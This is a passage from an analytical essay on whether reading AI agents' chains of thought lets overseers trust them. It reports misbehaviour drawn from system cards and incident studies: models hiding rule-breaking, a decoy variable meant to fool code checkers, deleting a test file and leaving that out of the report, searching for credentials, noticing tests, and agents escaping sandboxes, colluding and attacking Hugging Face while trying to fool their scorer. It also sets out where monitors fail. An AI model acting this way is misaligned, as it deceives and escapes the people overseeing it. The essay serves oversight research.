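Monitors also improved when the agent was questioned afterwards, for example about whether it had used a hint in a meaningful way. They improved more when they could read the agent's reasoning about the question than when they saw only its reply, which suggests that the models' reasoning contained information they withheld from the user. OpenAI calls these results preliminary.

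### Newer models and real work

By April 2026 the results still looked good on average. In its safety report on GPT-5.5, OpenAI found that the model was about as monitorable as earlier models in the GPT-5 series. OpenAI also tested the monitor it uses on its internal coding agents. This test covers the whole monitoring system, so it does not show how much the chain of thought contributed, but it includes transcripts of real work as well as artificial tests.

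The monitor rates misbehaviour from 0 to 4. OpenAI had it classify 21 real transcripts, which reviewers had placed at severity 3, ten times each. The monitor rated them 3 or higher 97.6 per cent of the time. On 63 borderline transcripts, that figure fell to 69 per cent.

The monitor did much worse on kinds of misbehaviour that its instructions didn't mention. To simulate a new problem, OpenAI removed one category at a time from the instructions and ran the monitor again. It still rated 95 per cent of the severity-3 cases at 2 or higher, but fewer than half at 3. The human reviewers mainly read transcripts rated 3 or 4, so most of these cases would probably not have reached a person. OpenAI says it is developing further stages to pick out unusual cases from the lower ratings.

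GPT-5.5 also did worse than its predecessors on two evaluations built from health questions. In one, the agent considered the correct answer but gave a different one, and the monitor mistook the answer it had considered for its final choice. New instructions to the monitor helped only a little, though these errors were rare and monitorability on the test was still 96 per cent. In the other, the prompt included the patient's own guess at the diagnosis. The agent was wary of the guess in its reasoning, sometimes considering whether it was a trap, and did not visibly rely on it, yet was more likely to give the patient's diagnosis as its answer. OpenAI judged that the monitor had interpreted this reasoning sensibly and that the agent had become less faithful. Bürger and colleagues found the same pattern with other facts about patients. A better monitor might fix the first problem but would struggle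 with the second, because the guess's influence does not appear in the text.

### Whether models can control what they write

Monitoring would be much less reliable if a model could choose what its reasoning revealed. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* (2026) reports an indirect test of this ability. The test has more than 13,000 tasks, each pairing an ordinary problem with an instruction about how to write the reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters.

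The 13 models tested were very bad at this, with the frontier models complying between 0.1 and 15.4 per cent of the time. They often noted in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, but kept breaking it. Larger models had somewhat more control, while longer reasoning and further training reduced it. In one small open model, control fell more than tenfold during reinforcement learning. GPT-5.5 continued the trend a few months later, complying 0.2 per cent of the time in chains of thought 50,000 characters long, compared with 0.3 per cent for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

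Writing in lowercase is very different from hiding a plan, and OpenAI acknowledges that the ideal test would use models that already have bad goals. Some kinds of control may also not be dangerous. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis, 2026) compared twelve models and found that control over adding text or changing its style mostly went with higher monitorability, while control over leaving things out sometimes went with lower monitorability. A low average control score could therefore hide an increase in the ability to leave things out, which matters most for evasion.

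The reassuring result holds less well for later models. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra controls its chain of thought better than its predecessor and can sometimes evade monitors when testers push it to.

### What the text tells a monitor

Even an agent that hides nothing may write reasoning from which a monitor can't predict its behaviour. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, work out how much a monitor could learn at best. Let X be the prompt, Z the chain of thought, O the output, and Y the property of the output that the monitor has to predict, such as whether the code cheats. Let δ be the accuracy that an ideal monitor gains from reading the chain of thought in addition to the prompt. They prove that

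0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 I(Y; Z | X)).

The conditional mutual information I(Y; Z | X) measures how much the chain of thought reveals about the property beyond what the prompt does. If it is 0.02 nats (about 0.03 bits), reading the reasoning can raise accuracy by at most 20 percentage points. If it is zero, reading the reasoning can't improve the accuracy of any monitor, however capable.

This puts a limit on the argument from necessity. If a model needs its chain of thought to do a task, the chain of thought must carry some information about the output. But Anwar and colleagues show that this information has two components:

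I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | Y, X).

The monitor can use only I(Y; Z | X). The other component concerns everything else about the output. For example, the postage agent might use its reasoning to decide which file to edit and how to arrange the code, but write nothing that indicates whether the edit works for parcels of other weights. The agent would then depend on its chain of thought, but a monitor reading it would learn nothing about the cheat.

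Real monitors also fall short of the ideal one, and Anwar and colleagues trace the shortfall to two kinds of error. The *information gap* is the monitor's error in predicting what the agent will do, given the agent's reasoning. For example, it might predict an honest edit when the agent is about to special-case 25 kilograms. The *elicitation error* is the monitor's error in judging the output, which would remain even if the monitor were given the exact output. It might correctly predict the special case but not classify it as a cheat. If the two errors add up to ε, the monitor's accuracy can differ from the ideal by at most √(2ε), so errors totalling 0.02 could again lower accuracy by up to 20 percentage points.

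The distinction is useful because the two errors have different remedies. A more capable monitor, or one with more time to reason, should make fewer elicitation errors. Closing the information gap requires better knowledge of the particular agent. In theory, using the agent's own model as the monitor closes the gap completely, but an overseer who suspects that model of having bad goals may be reluctant to rely on it. Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation errors to dominate in current models, although the GPT-5.5 monitor that mistook a possible answer for the chosen one looks more like a case of the information gap. Anwar and colleagues also point out that δ depends on the model as well as the task, and propose a training method to raise δ.

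### Which steps of the reasoning matter

A reader can understand every sentence of a chain of thought without knowing which ones affected the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a geometry problem. The model flagged two possible mistakes in its work, first in the problem setup and later in the position of point A. Although the two remarks look equally important, the first did not change the model's chance of reaching its eventual answer. The second uncovered a sign error and raised that chance from about 52 to 94 per cent.

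They obtained these figures by cutting the reasoning off after each step and having the model finish it 50 times from there. They took the share of attempts that reached the original answer as the model's chance of reaching it from that point, and measured a step's importance by how much adding it changed that chance. They counted a step as consequential if it very probably changed the chance by more than ten percentage points. In the model they studied most closely, fewer than one step in forty was consequential.

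Other language models were poor at picking out these steps from the text. On a standard measure of how well a ranking puts rare items near the top, the best judge without special training scored about a ninth of the maximum that noise in the data allowed. Judges trained for the task reached roughly half of that maximum when the answer was wrong, but only 10 to 20 per cent of it when the answer was right.

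These experiments tested small Qwen models on mathematics problems, mostly with extended reasoning mode switched off, so the numbers may not carry over to large coding agents. Du and colleagues also acknowledge that a logically necessary step can score zero on the measure if the model was certain to take some such step anyway. And a monitor can flag a cheat without knowing how much "Let's hack" contributed to it. The results cast more doubt on whether an overseer can read a chain of thought to find out why the agent acted as it did.

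One of Du and colleagues' smaller experiments may help explain why OpenAI found so little to monitor on Scruples, whose questions ask whether someone behaved badly. They took 100 examples in which most people thought the narrator was in the wrong, and added a cue suggesting otherwise. A small Qwen model, this time with its reasoning mode on, gave the answer the cue suggested 95 per cent of the time, up from 37 per cent without the cue. The share of its responses containing at least one consequential step fell from 58 per cent to 15 per cent when the cue was added. In most of the cued responses, no step made much difference to the answer, so a monitor would have had little chance of finding the cause in the reasoning.

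## Why a readable plan does not show that an agent's goals are acceptable

Readable reasoning helps an overseer find out what an agent plans to do, but it does not show that the agent's goals are acceptable. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini treat it as a reason to trust those goals, arguing that people can learn what a language agent's goals are by reading its memory. This inference can fail in four ways. The text may accurately state a bad goal, or the stated goal may not be the one that guides the agent's actions. A plan may do harm through steps that all look harmless. And an agent may have a bad disposition that no situation has yet brought out.

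### An honest account of a bad plan

An overseer who reads a plan correctly may learn that the agent is misbehaving. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a clear case. An earlier version of the model was working on a question whose answer was in database records it had been told not to read. While debugging something else, it ran a search that was too broad, and the answer appeared in the results. The model submitted the leaked figure without mentioning the leak. It also widened the margin of error, reasoning openly that the interval should look "tight but not implausibly tight".

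A monitor would have had little trouble reading this text, but that did not make the model's conduct acceptable. Anthropic saw such cover-ups in fewer than one in 100,000 interactions with earlier versions of the model, and found no clear case in the final version. The company thinks the model was trying to complete its task by unwanted means rather than pursuing a hidden goal. That makes the case less alarming, but overseers still could not endorse a disposition to conceal rule-breaking, whatever its purpose.

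Yudkowsky and Soares give older examples in *But some AIs partly think in English — doesn’t that help?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book on the dangers of superhuman AI. OpenAI's o1 wrote to itself, "Perhaps the best approach is to play dumb." GPT-4, trying to get a hired worker to solve a test meant to keep out bots, wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that seeing such sentences helps, but they argue that a warning sign is very different from a way to fix the problem.

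### The instruction and the disposition

An agent's trained dispositions can conflict with its written instructions without any sign of this in its chain of thought. One of Mythos Preview's training tasks prohibited macros (small programs that run inside an application), Python and scripts. The model used macros anyway. At the top of its script, it defined a variable called "No_macro_used", set it to "True", and never used it again. Its chain of thought contained nothing about how the work would be graded.

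Anthropic also examined the model's activations, the lists of numbers its layers produce as it processes each token, using a tool that turns them into English descriptions. The descriptions at the variable's name included "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics", and another mentioned signalling to "potential checkers". If the descriptions are accurate, the model was representing a way to mislead an automatic checker but did not mention this in its written reasoning. Anthropic did not test whether this internal state caused the model to add the variable. But the variable is suspicious even without the descriptions, because it did nothing in the script and its name and value gave false information.

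An overseer who read only the instruction and the chain of thought would have found a ban on macros and no plan to deceive anyone. Someone who read the script could have noticed the contradiction, which is a good reason to monitor an agent's actions as well as its reasoning.

Another Anthropic experiment shows more directly that training affects how a model carries out instructions. Researchers cut off transcripts of misbehaviour just before the bad action. The finished model and its pretrained version, which had not yet been trained to be an assistant, each continued from there. The finished model cheated on tasks and overstepped its instructions more often, though it was somewhat less prone to concealment and destructive actions. Anthropic traced some of the changes to training data that had reinforced very similar behaviour. The comparison is rough, since it is hard to say how a pretrained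 model naturally behaves as an agent. But both versions continued from the same text, so different instructions can't explain the result.

A model's output sometimes does not match its reasoning. *excerpts and notes on mythos model card*, a forum post that quotes the system card, describes a test in which models had to continue work that already contained small acts of sabotage against safety research. An earlier version of Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in 12 per cent of cases and a later one in 7 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. When Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, its output did not match its reasoning 65 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for Opus 4.6. A monitor can catch this by comparing the reasoning with the output, but not by reading the reasoning alone. A training error may have contributed, since Anthropic accidentally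 trained against the model's chain of thought in around 8 per cent of training episodes, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*.

### Harmless steps in a harmful plan

A chain of thought can be complete and faithful and still contain no sentence that looks suspicious. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that writes down a model of its situation, scores the possible actions with a metric, and takes the highest-scoring one. That action might involve lying to its operators and cheating them, but the AI would never have to think the words "lie" or "cheat", because it only compares scores.

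Suppose a shop owner asks an agent to cut the cost of complaints about late parcels. The agent estimates the average cost of three replies: £26 for a refund, £10 for a voucher, and £2 for a message saying that the period for claims has ended. It chooses the message. Every line of its reasoning is about cost, and every estimate may be accurate. But the period for claims is still open, so the message is a lie. The agent chose it without hiding any dishonest intention in its reasoning, because it left honesty out of the calculation and the cheapest reply happened to be false.

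A monitor that looks for bad intentions will miss this. To catch it, a monitor needs the shop's rules on claims and has to work out how the message will affect customers. Anwar and colleagues would call the failure an elicitation error, because the monitor can predict exactly what the agent will send and still not identify it as misbehaviour.

Mythos Preview did something similar when it had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke a test that had been passing, and the model then deleted the file containing that test. It reasoned that the ban on modifying test files did not cover deleting one, and that this file was out of date and no longer needed. It correctly reported that all five target tests passed but didn't mention the deletion. A monitor that judged these statements one at a time might accept each of them. Detecting the problem requires considering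 why someone who wants working code would forbid changes to the tests.

Yudkowsky and Soares predict that AIs will do more reasoning of this kind as they become smarter, and that they will develop abbreviations and styles of note-taking that people can't decode. But monitors will improve too, and a more capable monitor should be better at detecting the overall plan behind a series of innocent steps. Whether such plans become harder to catch depends on whether the AIs or the monitors improve faster.

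### Goals that no situation has called on

An agent can also have a bad disposition that has not yet affected its behavior. Suppose it would take money from its owner's account if it ever had access. It may reason honestly about every task it receives and never mention theft, because none of the tasks involves an account, so a monitor would have no hidden plan to find.

Anthropic found that Mythos Preview most often tried to get around restrictions when it lacked the access it needed for a task, or when an outage or a bug stopped it from working. For example, when it had no credentials for the messaging service Slack, it sometimes searched for them. An overseer who read its plans only when everything was working might have found no sign of this behavior.

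Anthropic held the first version back for 24 hours to run about a dozen sets of tests before letting staff use it in their coding tools. The most worrying behaviour came to light only during later use. Anthropic explains that its automated tester cannot easily imitate very long working sessions, that a small group of testers can't reproduce the variety of real work, and that many of the worst behaviours are rare. Anthropic detected attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than one in 10,000 of the model's outputs. At exactly that rate, a test of 1,000 outputs would have about a 90 per cent chance of containing no attempts.

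A test may also fail to reveal a disposition because the model recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic estimates from Mythos Preview's activations that the model privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29 per cent of the transcripts from Anthropic's main behavioural tests. When researchers suppressed the internal representations of being tested in an early version of the model, it became more willing to cooperate with misuse, but its tendencies towards deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. So recognising a test can make a model look better behaved than it is, though the effect in this experiment was modest.

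### What a silent monitor proves

Bayes' rule shows how much an overseer should conclude when a monitor flags nothing. Let *p* be the probability that the agent has bad goals before any monitoring. Let *f* be the chance that the monitor flags an agent with bad goals, and *g* the chance that it flags one with good goals. Then

P(bad goals | no flag) = *p*(1 − *f*) / [*p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *g*)].

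In an invented example, 200 of 1,000 agents have bad goals (*p* = 0.2), and the monitor gives a false alarm for 1 per cent of the good ones (*g* = 0.01). It therefore flags 8 of the 800 good agents and passes the other 792. The result depends on how many of the 200 bad agents it flags.

| Chance of flagging an agent with bad goals | Bad agents that pass | Good agents that pass | Chance that an agent that passes has bad goals |
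|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | 792 | 2.5% |
| 30% | 140 | 792 | 15% |
| 1% | 198 | 792 | 20% |

In the top row, the absence of a flag is strong evidence that an agent's goals are good. In the bottom row it is no evidence at all, because the monitor flags bad agents no more often than good ones, so the overseer's estimate stays at the original 20 per cent. This holds even if every agent's reasoning is perfectly easy to read.

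The flagging rate *f* is easy to overestimate, because it depends partly on whether the situation brings out the bad goal. Suppose a monitor flags 90 per cent of the bad goals that tests bring out, but the tests bring them out in only a third of the agents that have them. Then *f* is about 30 per cent, and an agent that isn't flagged has a 15 per cent chance of having bad goals, rather than the 2.5 per cent it would have if *f* were 90 per cent. If the tests never bring out bad goals, the monitor raises only false alarms, and the chance stays at 20 per cent.

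For this reason, the 95 per cent recall that Baker and colleagues reported can't serve as *f*, since it covers only runs in which the agent did cheat. An overseer can infer little from it about an agent that would cheat in some other situation.

The starting probability of bad goals also matters. Yudkowsky and Soares think that even if engineers monitored every thought they could read and froze every AI caught with a suspicious one, the AIs that got through would probably not be friendly, because an AI that looks friendly is far easier to build than one that is. Someone who agrees might start from a 95 per cent chance of bad goals. If the best monitor in the table then flagged nothing, the chance would still be about 66 per cent. Two people can therefore agree about how well a monitor works and still disagree about whether to trust an agent that passes.

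### Trusting agents as we trust people

One reply is that people can't inspect each other's dispositions either. An employer trusts a bookkeeper because the reasons she gives make sense and her conduct over the years has matched them. On this view, the same kind of evidence should be enough to trust an agent that writes down far more of its reasoning than she does.

We trust people's stated reasons even though they are not very reliable. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) recounts an experiment by Johansson and colleagues (2005), who asked participants to choose the more attractive of two faces and then sometimes secretly swapped the pictures. Many participants didn't notice, and gave reasons for choosing the face they had rejected. The psychologists Ericsson and Simon argued that people describe what they are attending to during a task more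 reliably than they explain afterwards why they did something. A chain of thought is more like the first kind of report, at least in its timing, although the comparison between people and language models is loose.

The reply is right that a record counts as evidence. If the prior chance of bad goals is 20 per cent, as before, and each task gives the monitor an independent 30 per cent chance of flagging an agent with bad goals, then ten tasks without a flag reduce the chance of bad goals to less than 1 per cent. Anthropic's evidence on Mythos Preview includes a record of this kind, drawn from several hundred thousand training transcripts and from extensive use by its own staff. Anthropic found no significant evidence of coherent misaligned goals, and describes the model's reasoning as "generally both legible and predictive of its actions". This evidence deserves much more weight than one unflagged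 chain of thought.

Tasks don't provide independent evidence if they all fail to bring out the same goal. Suppose that half of the bad agents have goals that ordinary tasks bring out 30 per cent of the time, while the other half would misbehave only if they controlled a bank account, which no task gives them. After ten tasks without a flag, the chance that the agent has bad goals is still about 11 per cent, and a thousand more similar tasks would barely change it. A few tasks that involve a bank account, and that the agent doesn't recognise as tests, would be far more informative.

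People tend to give new responsibilities to an agent with a good record. Anthropic considers Mythos Preview its best-aligned model to date but thinks the model probably also poses the greatest alignment-related risk. It compares the model to an experienced mountain guide, who may put clients in more danger than a careless novice because people hire her for harder climbs. Staff gave the model more access and intervened less often because it was so reliable, and it then faced situations that its earlier record did not cover.

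When a bookkeeper becomes the finance director, companies require a second signature on large payments and bring in auditors rather than relying only on her record and her explanations. The comparison with people therefore justifies trusting an agent with work similar to what it has already done well, but it supports keeping independent checks on anything beyond that.

### Reading activations as text

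If an agent's text can leave out what steers it, researchers can read the network's activations instead. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the tool that Anthropic used in the macro case, a natural language autoencoder. It consists of two modified copies of the model. One copy receives an activation *h*, the list of numbers at one layer for one token, and writes a short description of it. The other copy receives only the description and produces an estimate *ĥ* of the original numbers. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the squared distance ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖². The trained tools recover 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the activations, where always guessing the average would score zero.

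A tool that translates a model's activations into text descriptions can reveal things that the model leaves out of its own text. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 had to give a random odd number, but its prompt also contained a formula that rewarded even ones. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, though the descriptions of its activations mentioned it. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description, converted the original and edited versions back into activations, and added the difference to the network. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. This is better evidence than a description alone because it shows that the internal state being described influenced the answer. But the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

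In another test, researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored and to hide that it was doing so. Automated auditors using the tool could identify this motive without seeing any of the training data.

Šekrst and Geld object that a description can be good enough to reproduce an activation without being true. They imagine a description which says that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the state is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be all the second copy needs to reproduce the activation, so the claim about what the model is deciding could be false without affecting the score. An overseer can check such a claim by changing the state and watching what the model does, as in the experiment with odd numbers, but nobody did this in the macro case.

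Šekrst and Geld add that the checks are weakest for commercial models, where they matter most. Researchers could confirm the concealed motive in the audit because they had put it there, but nobody knows in advance what motives a commercial model has. Šekrst and Geld also doubt that the experiment with odd numbers reveals a belief, since the state might be a representation of the instructions or a leaning towards certain outputs. This second doubt matters less for safety, because an overseer who finds a state that reliably produces cheating has learned something useful, whether or not the state is a belief.

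The descriptions also have practical limits. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that they often contain false details about the text the model has just read, so the researchers look for themes that recur across many tokens. Because each description is about 500 tokens long, describing every token is impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens, which coding agents often produce. Sampling tokens instead can miss things. In a test where the model had a chance to blackmail an engineer, descriptions at 50 random tokens revealed less often than the model's own words that it suspected it was being tested.

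Activation readings can raise the chance of catching an intention that the chain of thought leaves out, particularly when someone follows them up with an experiment. They are less likely to help with a goal that no situation has triggered, because the activations may contain nothing about it. In the audit, some descriptions of the activations mentioned the concealed motive even when the prompt was a general question. But that model had been trained to act on the motive in everyday conversations, even adding chocolate to recipes.

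## What can be done after a bad intention has been read

Suppose the monitor works, and the overseer reads the postage agent's plan to satisfy only the failing test before the agent's edit goes through. The developer still has a model that will probably try something similar again. The developer can respond in five ways, which differ mainly in how directly they address the cause, which lies in the model's weights and the training that shaped them.

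| Response | What it needs | What it changes | Is the cause gone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the action | A flag that arrives in time, and the authority to act on it | One edit | No, the model is as likely as before to plan the next cheat |
| Withdraw the model | A developer willing to lose it | Which model runs | Only in part, since the same training could produce another such model |
| Repair the task or scoring | Knowledge of which tasks rewarded the cheat | What later training rewards | Not in the existing model until it has trained further |
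| Retrain on better behaviour | A way to score good conduct, and fresh tests | The weights | Possibly, but only new situations can show it |
| Penalise the flagged reasoning | A monitor whose verdicts lower the reward | The weights, though perhaps only what the model writes | Unclear, since the model may go on cheating without mentioning it |

### From blocking to retraining

Blocking a harmful action depends on speed. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system in which detectors read the model's activations at every token and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after the system flags worrying activity. For the most serious alerts it pages staff, who should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the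 alarm is false. An agent could therefore carry on for about an hour. The monitoring also needs a lot of computing power, roughly 20 per cent of what the monitored models use. Codex has a quicker check for single actions, in which a second model reviews any tool call that needs special permissions before the program carries it out.

A developer can also change the instructions and software that a model runs with. OpenAI's technical report on a break-in by its own agents in July 2026 describes a test of how readily a model attacks computer systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, the rate of such attacks fell by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the standing instructions and software of a commercial product, rather than the sparse set-up that researchers use. This change leaves the model's weights alone, so the disposition is still there for anyone who runs the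 model with sparser instructions.

Withdrawing the model is more thorough. After the break-in, OpenAI quarantined the weights of the research model most responsible for it. That doesn't change the tasks and scoring that shaped the model, so a successor trained on them could pick up the same habits.

Repairing the faulty tasks deals with that problem if the developer can find them. OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it has observed but still misses some. It also notes that a shortcut is sometimes what a user wants, which makes it hard to separate reward hacks from acceptable shortcuts. Patching a task also doesn't by itself change the existing model. Besides improving the postage tests and retraining the model, the developer could reward the agent for reporting that a task is broken or impossible, so that it has an acceptable option when no honest solution exists.

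### Two claims in Yudkowsky's point 26

Yudkowsky thinks that reading a bad plan would not save us from a sufficiently capable system. In point 26 of a long list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone, published on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's website, he supposes that the overseer knows exactly what is going on inside an AGI that is still too weak to kill us. He writes that if DeepMind refused to run that system and Facebook AI Research destroyed the world two years later, we would merely die "with more dignity". He adds that knowing a medium-strength system is planning to kill us does not let us build a high-strength system that isn't.

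The pessimistic conclusion depends on two claims, and it is easy to accept one because the other sounds right. The first, a technical claim, is that nobody knows how to turn the discovery of a bad intention into a repair that would hold in a stronger system. The second, a claim about institutions, is that if one developer stops, another will build the system anyway. Both are needed because a developer with a reliable repair could fix a model that had a murderous plan and carry on, while developers who all stopped would have time to look for a repair.

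Yudkowsky's technical claim leaves room for fixing some faults in today's models, but he expects some problems to stay hidden until a system is very capable, and others to come back after a first patch. One of the hidden problems is an AI that deliberately appears more aligned than it is. He reasons that if this problem appears about as early as the average problem of superintelligence, around half of those problems will appear only after it. He thinks training against a toy version of such a problem would produce local patches that break in a much more capable system, where a failure would leave nobody to try again.

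In *Why not just read the AI's thoughts?*, another online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an alarm that sounds whenever an AI's preferences diverge from ours is not enough for engineers to build an AI with better preferences. Models often make up answers and state them confidently, and no engineer understands exactly which mechanisms are responsible, let alone how to remove them. Removing the "deceptive" parts would be harder still.

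Yudkowsky and Soares's main illustration, in *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, is the submersible Titan, which OceanGate built to take paying customers to the wreck of the Titanic. OceanGate fitted the carbon-fibre hull with acoustic sensors and strain gauges, and cited them in reply to people who said the hull would fail. In January 2018 its director of marine operations, David Lochridge, warned that monitoring was not enough when a hull could fail within milliseconds. OceanGate fired him. In July 2022 passengers heard a loud bang on the way up, and the gauges recorded a permanent change in strain. The submersible made a few more deep dives without trouble. In June 2023 the hull imploded, killing everyone aboard, including OceanGate's co-founder, Stockton Rush. Yudkowsky and Soares say that OceanGate had measurements but no theory of which measurements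 were dangerous, and they think AI companies are in the same position.

The comparison supports the second claim better than the first. Lochridge knew what to do, and refused to authorise crewed tests until someone had scanned the hull for flaws. OceanGate could also have stopped diving without a theory of carbon fibre. A change in strain takes an engineer to interpret, but anyone can understand the postage agent's plan to satisfy one test from reading its chain of thought. The comparison fits better when the question is what the plan implies about a more capable successor, because nobody has a theory that uses a model's cheating on thin tests to predict what the next model will do with a bank account.

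### Repairing ten known failures

The technical claim can be tested to some extent, because researchers do attempt repairs. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for training methods that would reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour:

- Sycophancy, or giving in to a user's false belief
- Complying with harmful requests disguised by a "jailbreak"
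- Obeying instructions hidden in material the model is processing
- Power seeking
- Deception
- Making claims that a source does not support
- Social bias
- Privacy violations
- Reward hacking
- Concealing uncertainty

Five agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a method, trained a small open model for about half an hour and shared their scores. They could not copy answers from a stronger model or use any of the test data, and a monitor read their code to enforce both rules.

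For each public test of a failure, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score a method closed:

closed = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline).

A model that tells the truth under pressure 40 per cent of the time before training and 70 per cent afterwards has closed half the gap to 100 per cent. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the fraction closed over three to five tests. A method that closes half the gap on two tests and none of it on a third has an ordinary average of 0.33 but a geometric mean of zero, so a method has to improve results on every test to score above zero. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

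Chen and colleagues then checked whether the improvement carried over to situations the agents had not been optimising for. The top method for each of the ten failures beat the untrained model on a further test the agents never saw. The methods the researchers selected also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. In Petri, a tool in which an AI auditor tries to bring out misbehaviour in conversation, these methods did better than the baseline for almost every failure and conversation length. Optimising for only one test did not produce this general improvement.

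So people, or at least agents that people set to work, know how to partly reduce bad behaviour in the weights. In two comparisons on sycophancy, the complete system closed 23 and 29 per cent of the gap. It still did better than 28 experienced safety researchers, whose 30 ideas covered seven of the failures. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison favoured the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

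Another experiment is closer to Yudkowsky's case, in which the system being repaired is stronger than the one repairing it. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 made more than 50 attempts over about 60 hours. The best resulting model, trained on only about 2,400 examples, scored 65 per cent on the Petri audit, against 72 per cent for the model Anthropic released. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that made the model more aware of being tested. But Petri was the target of the optimisation here, whereas in the main experiments it was an independent check, so the 65 per cent is weaker evidence of a general change.

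None of this addresses the narrow version of Yudkowsky's claim, because every repair began with a failure that somebody had already described and measured. Chen and colleagues say that the agents have nothing to optimise against when a failure is rare or unknown, and that each attempt would be slow and expensive when a failure emerges only over days of work. They also did not test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. A developer might stop the postage agent from special-casing tests and then train it on thousands of new coding problems, some with tests just as thin as the first. It would be unsurprising if the special-casing then came back.

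Reading an agent's reasoning could help with the shortage of measurements. Chen and colleagues propose a tool that would take a few transcripts of a newly discovered failure and generate a realistic test that reliably reproduces it. The tool remains a proposal, but if it worked, a flagged chain of thought could be used to develop a repair. Detecting a fault does not fix it, but it does provide a description of the fault, and all ten of these repairs started with such a description.

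Some of the agents that searched for repairs also misbehaved. A monitor read their transcripts, including their chains of thought, and Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases (2.4 per cent). Most of these agents had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. Eight tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. Chen and colleagues excluded the offending results. This protected the study but did not make the agents less likely to cheat.

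Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) worry in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated alignment research could fail even if no agent cheats. Much of alignment research consists of vague tasks whose results are hard to check. Automated researchers could produce convincing work on these tasks with critical errors that neither people nor other agents notice, and a developer would then be wrongly confident that it had aligned a system. Chen and colleagues avoided most of this danger by choosing failures with ready-made tests, but the danger grows as the failures become harder to define.

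### What OpenAI's agents wrote in July 2026

In July 2026, during an evaluation of hacking skills, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environments and attacked OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk and Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research studied about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). They found that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

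The agents wrote very openly about what they were doing. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. A few refused to take part. Those with doubts usually continued anyway, including one that wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The agents hardly ever considered alerting a human.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was already monitoring chains of thought in many of its training runs and in most of its internal coding work, but not in these evaluations, so nobody there was reading this as it happened. In the earlier calculation of what readable plans add, *d* was therefore zero, however clearly the agents wrote. OpenAI estimates that its present monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That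 estimate may be slightly optimistic, because OpenAI had by then improved its monitoring techniques with hindsight about this kind of behaviour.

OpenAI also had earlier warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and gaining internet access it should not have had. In early July heavy agent activity knocked out a shared software service. OpenAI opened a security incident and rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the messages, then resumed the evaluations. The people in charge of that response either did not know about the board or did not understand its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several such signs and failed to act on them. This resembles the Titan's last year, when dives continued after the gauges had recorded the change in strain.

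The resemblance ends after the accident, because investigators could reconstruct much of what these agents had been thinking. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that if a superintelligence killed everyone and we could somehow go back a week, experts still would not know what it had been thinking. The evaluation, called ExploitGym, asked each agent to retrieve a secret string by exploiting a specified flaw in a program, which was impossible for many of the programs. The agents soon worked out how to get the string by cheating. But they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them, so they tried to learn how it worked and how to fool it. Of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer.

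The belief was false. OpenAI's scorer didn't check how an agent had obtained the string, so the cheats would have passed without any attack on Hugging Face.

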